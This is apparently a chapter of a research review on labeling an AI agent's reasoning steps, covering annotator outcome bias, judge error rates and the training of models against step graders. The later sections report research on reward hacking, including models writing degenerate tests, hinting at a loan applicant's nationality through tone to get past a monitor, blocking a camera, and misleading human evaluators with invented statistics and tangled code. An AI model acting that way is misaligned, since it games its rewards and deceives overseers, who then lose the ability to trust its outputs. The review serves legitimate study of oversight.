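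In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to count lucky answers automatically. Fourteen models each attempted 150 puzzle-like problems, and 996 of their 2,100 solutions had the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro compared each step with a list of claims that people considered necessary for a solution, and a formula converted the results into a score from 0 to 10. Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and the paper calls these "lucky guesses".

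The 6.6% is not comparable with the trace error rates in *ProcessBench*. The formula deducts up to 3 points if a solution differs in length from the reference and up to 5 if it contains an early error. A solution with 50% more steps than the reference loses the full 3 points even if every step is valid. If such a solution has ten steps and the judge rejects only the first, it scores 1. A solution with a single error near the end could still score well, so the share of the 996 with at least one wrong step may be much higher than 6.6%.

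The judge's scores correlated moderately with human scores (0.64). Three of the 10 points in the human scores were for a correct final answer, so those scores partly measured the result. The study supports the claim that right answers can come from poor reasoning, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

### Outcome bias

People tend to give a decision's result too much weight when they judge the decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this with short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died.

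Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They read both versions of each case, placed far apart in the questionnaire. The table shows their average ratings.

| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
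| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician chooses between two tests, and the result indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician chooses between two tests, and the result indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

The average gap was 0.7 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not, but those seven still rated decisions higher after a success. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed the bias.

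Participants might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description revealed, in which case a good outcome would be reasonable evidence of a good decision. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets, and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided each one. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the outcome of the declined bet affected his rating, which averaged 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

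*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember their rating of the other version and repeat it. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the surgery succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. That gap is 1.1 times the typical spread of individual ratings, which is large for a psychology experiment. The gap for the patient's decision was 0.77 times the spread.

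The students in 1988 mostly thought that outcomes should not count, but most of the online participants thought that they should. Only 44 disagreed, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). Telling annotators to ignore the result would therefore contradict what many of them believe, and it might not remove the bias even in those who agree.

The bias also appears in other settings. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports it in all four parental dilemmas that 46 participants judged. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which journal reviewers received manuscripts that differed only in their results, and more reviewers recommended the version with positive results. This case is closest to step labeling because reviewers are experts whose job is to judge a method.

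None of these participants labeled the steps of an AI system, so the size of the bias in step labels is uncertain. The replication also used only one scenario. It told every group the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

Agent logs may make the problem worse in one respect. Baron and Hershey stated all the probabilities to exclude *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a known result was. Nobody states the probabilities in an agent's log, so an annotator who knows that the disk was full may come to think that the signs pointed to the disk all along, and then also give extra credit for the success.

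### Showing or hiding the result

Developers who collect step labels must decide whether to tell annotators how the task turned out. If annotators know the result, they will approve some steps that worked only by luck. Otherwise, they have to predict what each step would probably lead to.

Prediction is difficult because some mistakes become visible only later. Suppose that at step 9 an agent deletes a folder that looks unused, and at step 31 the program fails because it needed a file from that folder. An annotator who has read only to step 9 may not realize there was anything to check. One who has read to step 31 knows the file mattered, but may overestimate how obvious this was at step 9.

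Ignoring the result would also waste information. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the person who made the decision knew things that the judge does not, which is common with agents. To see how much the result should count, suppose an annotator's own reading of a step is right 80% of the time, whether the step is sound or not, and the reading suggests that a step was unsound. If half of all steps are sound, the probability that this one was sound is 20%. With the 70% and 40% success rates used earlier, learning that the task succeeded should raise it to about 30%. The step is still more likely to be unsound, so an annotator who marks it as sound because the task succeeded has given the result too much weight.

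It is also hard to hide the result from labelers. They can usually tell how the task went long before the last line of the log, so the labeling software would have to show them one step at a time. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on errors that model judges had flagged, the software displayed the agent's whole run beside the flagged errors. This gives reviewers the context they need to understand a step, but it also shows them what the step led to.

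Annotators could instead mark each step before they see what follows, then mark it again afterwards and give a reason for any change. A change would be justified if the reason cites something the agent knew or could have checked at the time. Comparing the two sets of marks would also measure how much the result influenced the annotators.

Rules about evidence may also help. In *AlphaDiana*, a study of agents on reasoning tasks, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did not accept a wrong final answer as enough to establish an error in the reasoning. Whoever assigned the label had to identify the mistaken claim or inference. This rule stops people from marking a step wrong only because the run failed, but they may still search failed runs for mistakes more thoroughly than successful ones. Aiyer and colleagues mention an experiment in which people showed less outcome bias after thinking about the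 intentions behind a decision. Before judging a step, annotators could similarly write down what the agent was trying to do and what information it had.

### Small errors over many steps

Even a very accurate judge is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long run. If a judge is right about 98% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 steps of a run right is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

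To have a 90% chance of judging all 50 steps correctly, it would need to be right about 99.8% of them.

The same judge would raise many false alarms. If one of the 50 steps is wrong, the judge will almost certainly catch it, but it will also reject about one of the 49 correct steps on average, so roughly half of its rejections would be mistaken. This is a bigger problem with first-error labeling. If only step 40 is wrong, the judge has to accept all 39 earlier steps to reach it, and its chance of marking step 40 as the first error is about 45%.

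Human annotators seem to label fewer than 98% of steps correctly. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labeled every step of runs by agents that use tools, and they agreed on 89.1%. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 6% of the time. At that rate, an annotator would label every step of a 50-step run correctly only about 5% of the time. This estimate is rough because some disagreements may come from different labeling conventions, and it overstates the experts' accuracy if they tended to make the same mistakes.

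Labeling errors are unlikely to be independent. They will probably cluster in confusing runs, so more runs would be labeled perfectly than the calculation suggests, though the average number of errors stays the same.

How much labeling errors matter depends on what the labels are for. Scattered random errors do little harm in training a grader. But someone who wants to know whether an entire run was sound, for example before letting an agent do similar work unsupervised, needs every label to be right.

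### Human labels of agents' work

Researchers have begun to collect human labels for agents, but their methods differ between studies. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, complain that every study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labeling tool. They also note that it is unclear whether the smallest unit to label should be a single click or command, one message from the model, or a whole subtask that one agent hands to another. Their tool exactly reproduced the 235 units of an earlier manual study, so software can apply a chosen division consistently, but a person still has to choose the division.

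Zhang and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to locate failures. They collected failed runs by 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that need web searches, files and calculation. Three experts in AI agents read the logs and, for each of 184 failures, named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason.

The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The researchers also left out most of one benchmark for their most elaborate system because that system's logs were too long and complex to annotate. The hardest cases are therefore missing from the data, as with contested mathematics solutions.

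The experts were looking for the *decisive error*. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action replaced by a correct one, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted to be correct. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

This definition is hard to apply. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong name at step 5, notices and corrects this at step 8, then misreads a table at step 20 and gives a wrong answer. Replacing step 5 leads to success if all the later steps are also corrected, so a literal reader would have to blame step 5, even though that mistake did no harm. The paper also describes annotators as choosing the most severe mistake, which would be step 20, but adds that severity can be subtle and even subjective.

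The definition also doesn't determine which actions were mistakes. An agent that investigates the software update first and runs out of time would have succeeded if it had checked the disk, but its choice was still sound. The annotator has to decide that a step was a mistake before using the thought experiment to test whether it was decisive.

Automated methods did badly on this task. The best method for identifying the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best for locating the step succeeded in only 14.2%. These results come from older models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. The dataset contains only failed runs, so it has no examples of lucky steps in successful ones.

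How much annotators agree seems to depend on what they judge. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators decided whether each of 2,264 actions by agents operating a computer served the user's task and, if not, how the action departed from it. Their agreement was 0.84, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Annotators can usually tell from the request and the screen whether a click serves the task, without predicting what will follow. The two experts who labeled steps for *AgentProcessBench* had a kappa of 0.77. *AgentProcessBench* reports that interaction and tool use made steps more ambiguous, which made labeling more tiring and the labels less consistent.

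*AlphaDiana* has the lowest agreement. Two annotators checked each of 42 failed attempts at reasoning tasks for 17 types of error, such as a faulty inference, a misread tool result or a needlessly repeated action. They agreed on 86.8% of the 714 decisions. But most types of error are absent from most attempts, so the annotators would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, and their kappa was only 0.47.

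The published figures imply that both annotators found an error in about 57 of the 714 decisions and only one did in about 94. When one annotator reported an error, the other also reported it only slightly more than half the time. Their task was also easier than step labeling in one respect, because the comparison counts only whether a type of error occurred, not where.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the same attempts. It agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of the decisions and with the other on 84.5%. The first figure is higher than the rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other. The model and the first annotator may both have been more accurate, or they may have read the definitions in the same way. Deciding between these explanations would require a better source of labels.

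A similar pattern appears in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behavior by agents. Three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels for the source of the risk in 82% to 86% of runs and for the resulting harm in 80% to 88%, but for how the agent had failed in only 60% to 72%. Identifying the failure requires judging the agent's conduct, while the source and the harm are largely facts about the situation. The three labels may also have had different numbers of options, which would affect these rates.

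To save time, some researchers have a model look for errors before people do. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs totaling more than 63,000 steps, about 35 per run. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, then two people read each complete run and decided the final labels. Their agreement (kappa) on failed runs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. But both people started from the same draft, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

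Checking the errors that model judges flag is still slow. Reviewers for *Counsel* took about 20 minutes per run for customer service tasks and 30 minutes for data analysis in code. The dataset includes only runs in which at least one judge had marked an error, so if all the judges accepted a lucky step and found nothing else wrong, no person reviewed the run.

Filtering can remove lucky steps from training data too. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a step grader for models that write software tests. They labeled each step twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model judge, and kept an attempt only if the two labels matched on every step. This removes many unreliable labels, but the labels should differ on a lucky step, because the rollouts succeed even though a careful judge would object to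 the step. Whenever the language model caught such a step, the filter discarded the whole attempt, and the grader lost an example of the kind of error it was meant to detect.

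## What happens when a model is trained to please a step grader

When a grader only chooses among finished solutions, its mistakes affect which solution gets used. Training a model on the grader's scores lets those mistakes also affect what the model writes later. A common argument that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding results doesn't cover steps that only look sound to the grader. The argument is that the model gains less by planning ahead to influence its later rewards, and it depends on conditions that many training methods break.

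### Why step feedback could discourage tampering

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the argument with an assistant that talks to the same user many times. If developers train it to maximize the user's total satisfaction, it can increase that total by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The user then reports being happier, and the higher ratings reinforce the steering. This is a form of *tampering*, in which a system corrupts the source of its own feedback.

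Suppose an honest recommendation gets a rating of 0.8 today, and the user gives another 0.8 tomorrow. A manipulative recommendation gets only 0.7 today, but makes the user so easy to please that tomorrow's rating is 1.0. Training on the total favors manipulation, 1.7 to 1.6. If training instead rewards each recommendation only for its own rating, it favors honesty, 0.8 to 0.7. The assistant could still manipulate the user, but it would get no reward for the effect on later ratings.

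This works only if the rating of an action does not depend on the action's results. If the user rates Monday's recommendation on Friday, after a week of manipulation, the rating includes the effect of the manipulation and so rewards it. The training method must also credit each action with only its own rating. Using a step grader does not guarantee this, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the scores of all later steps.

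Developers could instead look for tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues object that this stops only the tampering that people can detect, and that it is hard to tell whether a system has changed someone's preferences.

When the researchers trained a model on their own step grader, they treated every step as a separate episode, so a step earned nothing for raising the scores of later ones. Final answers still had some influence, because the researchers built the step grader from an outcome grader and kept whichever of five training rounds gave the fewest wrong final answers. Using final answers this way creates no incentive to tamper in arithmetic, because a solver cannot change the answer key. PRM800K's annotators also saw the correct answers, but the model could not influence those answers.

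### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation $s_i$ learns to take the action $a_i$ that maximizes its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

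Here $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing any results, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model therefore optimizes only the current step, and all the planning that training rewards comes from the overseer. In the terms used earlier for long tasks, the overseer estimates the value $Q(h, a)$ of each action, and the model learns to take the action with the highest estimate.

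Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about incentives by tracing how an action can affect the rewards that count towards it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes later situations and their rewards. All those rewards count towards the action, so the model can gain by controlling any of them. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the earlier action, so the model gains nothing by setting them up. It can still gain by influencing the approval of the current action, for example by making a human overseer believe that a bad action will turn out well.

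MONA therefore counters *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. It does not address a single bad step that the overseer approves.

The proof is also about what training rewards, which does not fully determine how a model behaves. A model could find a multi-step exploit by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020 because a model may learn to pursue its own goals within a task, even if training never rewards it for doing so.

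### Easy tests, hidden nationality and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues built three test environments. In the two that used a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same step scores. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In one experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was rewarded according to how many of those tests it passed. Another language model scored the tests for whether they were valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting this omission. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted. The tests were all correct, so they met the step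 grader's criteria, and the program passed them by returning its input unchanged.

The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It received less measured reward than the other model but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The other language-model environment was about loan applications. The model summarized an application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

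$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because the model had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 referred to "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income".

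The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid them. They suspect that Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before this training. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to pass information past a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that penalizing steps teaches models to hide things.

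In the last environment, a simple agent on a 4×4 grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, which let it get both boxes into the hole and earn two rewards instead of one. An agent that optimized over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. In a further test, MONA training removed this behavior from an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

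The researchers designed all three environments to contain an exploit that earned reward, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. They told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. A fourth environment, an auction in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to make bidders collude, gave inconclusive results because stable collusion never developed.

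### Why the overseer has to see ahead

A model trained with MONA can do better than its overseer would. If the overseer correctly estimates how well a human expert would finish the task after each possible action, choosing the action with the highest estimate can't do worse than the expert, and may do better, because the expert's own next action is one of the options. If the estimates instead assume the best possible continuation, the model learns the best possible strategy.

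Both results depend on accurate estimates. If the overseer cannot see why an action would help, the action gets little approval and the model does not learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. A model trained with MONA on their approval would be unlikely to learn such a move, but it would also be unlikely to learn a harmful plan that people failed to understand.

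In the grid experiment, the researchers varied the overseer's foresight by adding random noise to its estimates. When the estimates were accurate, the agent did the task properly while optimizing only a single step. When they were noisier, it had to count rewards several steps ahead to do the task reliably, and the further ahead it counted, the more often it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. But the safe horizon depends on how many steps the exploit takes, which developers would not know in practice.

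*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the grid experiment with approval from small learned classifiers instead of a calculated estimate. The agents never blocked the camera, but possibly only because the classifiers were too weak to teach them anything. The runs also lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The reproduction does not cover the programming or loan environments, so the evidence that MONA works with language models still comes from the team that proposed it.

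A developer who lacks a far-sighted overseer might try to get the estimates automatically, by letting a copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the exploit came back even though the model was still optimizing one step at a time.

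Rollout labels work in much the same way, so Farquhar and colleagues rule them out as a source of approval. A grader trained on them may be useful for mathematics, where the final check is an answer key. If the model can manipulate a task's results, however, such a grader does not satisfy the premise of the tampering argument, even though it scores every step.

### What optimization does to a grader's mistakes

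Even if a model cannot gain by planning ahead, it can gain from a grader's mistakes about the current step. A rare mistake can become a common one once a system searches for high scores. Suppose that one in every 1,000 steps a model might write is false but scores higher than any sound step. If the system keeps the best of $N$ candidates, the chance that it keeps a false one is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

If 0.1% of a model's candidate steps are false but score higher than any correct step, the grader will pick a false step about 9% of the time from the 96 candidates that DeepMind generated at each step. If the model then learned to imitate the kept steps perfectly, about 9% of its candidates in the next round would be false, and the grader would almost always pick one of them. Real models don't imitate perfectly, and a given mistake may be possible only on some problems, but training does compound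 errors in this way.

Gao and colleagues studied the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so they used one reward model as the "gold standard" and trained other reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimized language models to score well on these predictors. As a language model moved further from its starting point, its gold-standard score first rose and then fell. They call this *over-optimization*, and it occurred with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling.

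More labels might delay the decline, but these experiments don't show by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels without finding a clear law for its effect. Their design also treats the gold-standard model as always right, so it measures what happens when a grader imitates its source badly, but not what happens when the source itself is wrong, as when annotators share a blind spot.

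A model trained on a step grader's scores can learn to raise them without becoming more accurate. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained only on these scores came to score nearly perfectly while their accuracy stagnated. The paper attributes 43% of the increase in scores to changes in style rather than better reasoning.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people are also easier to fool after a model has trained on their approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a grader to predict human ratings, then training a model to score highly with it. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter language models this way, without trying to make either one deceptive.

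One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a grader built from human judgments of such arguments or a general one built from people's preferences between chatbot responses. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

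Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows their results in percent, before and after training. The last column covers problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | All verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
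|---|---|---|
| Questions, grader for this task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general grader | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model's training than before, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made the errors hard to find by reading. In the question task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

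Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models got more answers right, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

The evaluators judged whole outputs under time pressure, so we can't infer from the figures how much less reliable step labels would be. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether people who give more detailed feedback are harder to fool. Reading step by step might expose an invented statistic, and a limit on checking time like PRM800K's would penalize tangled code. But a false step that is short and easy to follow would stay within that limit, and training would favor it if annotators tended to accept it.

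### What has kept exploitation down

Training against a step grader does not always go wrong. In DeepMind's 2022 experiments, a model that had learned to imitate human solutions got 41.1% of final answers wrong when it answered each problem once, with no grader to pick among its attempts. Further training on right answers reduced this to 35.0%, training on the step grader to 34.4%, and training on the outcome grader to 31.2%. There was no clear sign that the model had learned to fool the step grader, since its trace error rate was about the same as when the grader only selected solutions.

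The researchers limited the model's opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes, perhaps without meaning to. They ran only five rounds of training and used final answers to choose among them, which would have helped them avoid a round in which the grader's scores had become misleading. Also, in school arithmetic, a step that looks right usually is right. For its proof writer, DeepSeek had to keep retraining the grader and use a second model to check the grader's reports.

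If a training method adds up the step scores, a model can get a higher reward by writing more steps. Five steps that each score 0.95 total 4.75, while twenty padded steps that each score 0.90 total 18. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports research that identified this summing as a primary cause of step-grader exploitation. Using the lowest score among the remaining steps instead greatly reduced the problem. In the example, the short solution would then score 0.95 and the padded one 0.90.

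Another option, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to reward each step with the logarithm of its score. Since the score is at most 1, its logarithm is never positive, so padding can no longer raise the total. But the model may then gain by writing fewer steps, perhaps by packing several inferences into one step that is harder to check. The textbook also warns that if a grader rewards steps that are merely plausible, the model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". No way of combining the scores prevents this, because a false step with a score of 0.99 counts as a good step under all three rules.

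Some developers therefore add a check on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the program runs. The model then gets no reward for convincing reasoning if the program fails, but it can still be rewarded for convincing but false reasoning if the program works.

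*Potential-based shaping* gives results even more control. Let $\Phi_t$ be the grader's opinion of the solution after step $t$. The method rewards each step with the change in that opinion, $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, and adds a reward $R$ for the final result. Over $T$ steps, the changes cancel except for the first and last values:

$$R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = R + \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

If the developers set $\Phi_T$ to zero for every finished solution, the total differs from $R$ only by a constant that the model can't influence. The step scores can speed up learning, but they don't change which strategy is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends step graders partly because of this guarantee. It also rates them as harder to exploit than outcome graders, but gives no experiment to support this.

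The guarantee stops a model from gaining in the long run by fooling the step grader, because it makes the result the only thing that counts. But this also brings back the incentive to tamper with the result and the reward for lucky steps. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the result is a formal proof that compiles, but not if it is a satisfaction rating.

### The pull back towards outcomes

MONA and shaping protect against different failures. If an overseer judges steps without seeing their results, the model has no reason to manipulate those results, but the overseer has to rely on how each step looks. Checking results exposes some steps that only looked good, but it also rewards the model for whatever makes the results look good. When an overseer understands the steps less well, checking results helps more, but manipulated results are also harder to notice.

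Researchers disagree about whether overseers should judge a model's answers by their consequences. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers a simulation of what would follow from an answer before they rate it. The aim is to reduce *sycophancy*, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. An overseer who sees the consequences of bad advice is less likely to reward it for being pleasant. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on consequences can bring back multi-step exploits, as it did with the loan applications. They would keep the overseer's judgment independent of results and use other methods to catch single bad steps.

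Their position is more persuasive for tasks in which the model can affect how people measure success. It is less persuasive in mathematics, where the model can't tamper with the answer key, and the key can reveal that a plausible solution is wrong. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that even there, rewarding only the answer teaches models to guess an answer and check whether it fits, because a guess can earn a reward, while giving up earns nothing. The paper suggests also penalizing the process during training, but does not test this.

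Consulting better forecasters does not fully separate approval from results either. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders expected it to do well.

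Developers can also make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, but they expect this limit to become a severe constraint for systems much more capable than people. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems and considered closer monitoring a better first response.

Results can influence training even if no reward depends on them, because developers use results to decide which model to keep. In the programming experiment, the model that wrote ten copies of an easy test had the higher measured reward. A developer without the separate set of good tests would have had good reason to choose it.

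## Tools that help people judge steps they could not judge alone

Reference solutions exist only for solved problems, so researchers have also tested help that doesn't need a known answer. A model can point out possible errors, split a hard question into easier ones, or argue against another model in front of a human judge.

A tool extends what people can judge only if it gives them something they can check. If a model marks a step as wrong and supplies a counterexample, the annotator can work through it. But if the model supplies only a verdict, the annotator has to decide whether to trust it, and an annotator who trusts it records the model's judgment as a human label.

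### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write *critiques*, short comments that each point out a flaw in an answer (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers listed as many flaws in each summary as they could, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen.

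Labelers listed about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. Some of the extra flaws could have been false criticisms that the labelers accepted from the model, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with critiques.

The people who planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism of their summaries was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms made without help and 71% of those made with it. Labelers with help made more valid criticisms per summary (0.96, up from 0.62), but the percentages imply that they also made more invalid ones (about 0.4, up from 0.2).

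Most of these labelers could probably have found the flaws by reading the passage more carefully. Their instructions were to read only as much as they needed. The experiment is good evidence that critiques reduce oversights, but it provides little evidence about whether they help with steps that an annotator lacks the knowledge to judge.

Computer code is a harder test. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that writes critiques of programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so every altered program had at least one known error. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

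In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique was that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds without having to trust CriticGPT, because "/safedir2" begins with the same characters.

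CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still "quite high". When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they reported false or trivial problems less often than CriticGPT did alone, but more often than people did alone. Their reviews were more complete than those of people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing bad criticisms, not by finding what the model had missed.

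McAleese and colleagues think unassisted contractors missed bugs mostly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked some knowledge, for example of a particular code library. A critique about an unfamiliar library may be the help a reviewer needs and also what the reviewer is least able to check.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and reconsidered the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates CriticGPT's benefit because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and persuasive critiques may have led some annotators to give lower ratings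 than the answers deserved.

Researchers know where they have planted errors, so they can count how often reviewers miss them. This partly overcomes the measurement limit, but people can plant only the kinds of error they understand, and the planted bugs in this study differed from the ones models make on their own.

### When people follow a wrong assistant

More recent studies separate how much evidence helps people from how much a verdict helps them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online raters whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

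When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were about 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled out, so the fuller assistance did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

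Raters can compare a quotation with the sentence they are judging, rather than mainly accepting or rejecting a verdict. But when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with the assistant's confidence made them less accurate overall. The study took its correct answers from careful human raters, so it could not test facts that such raters would get wrong.

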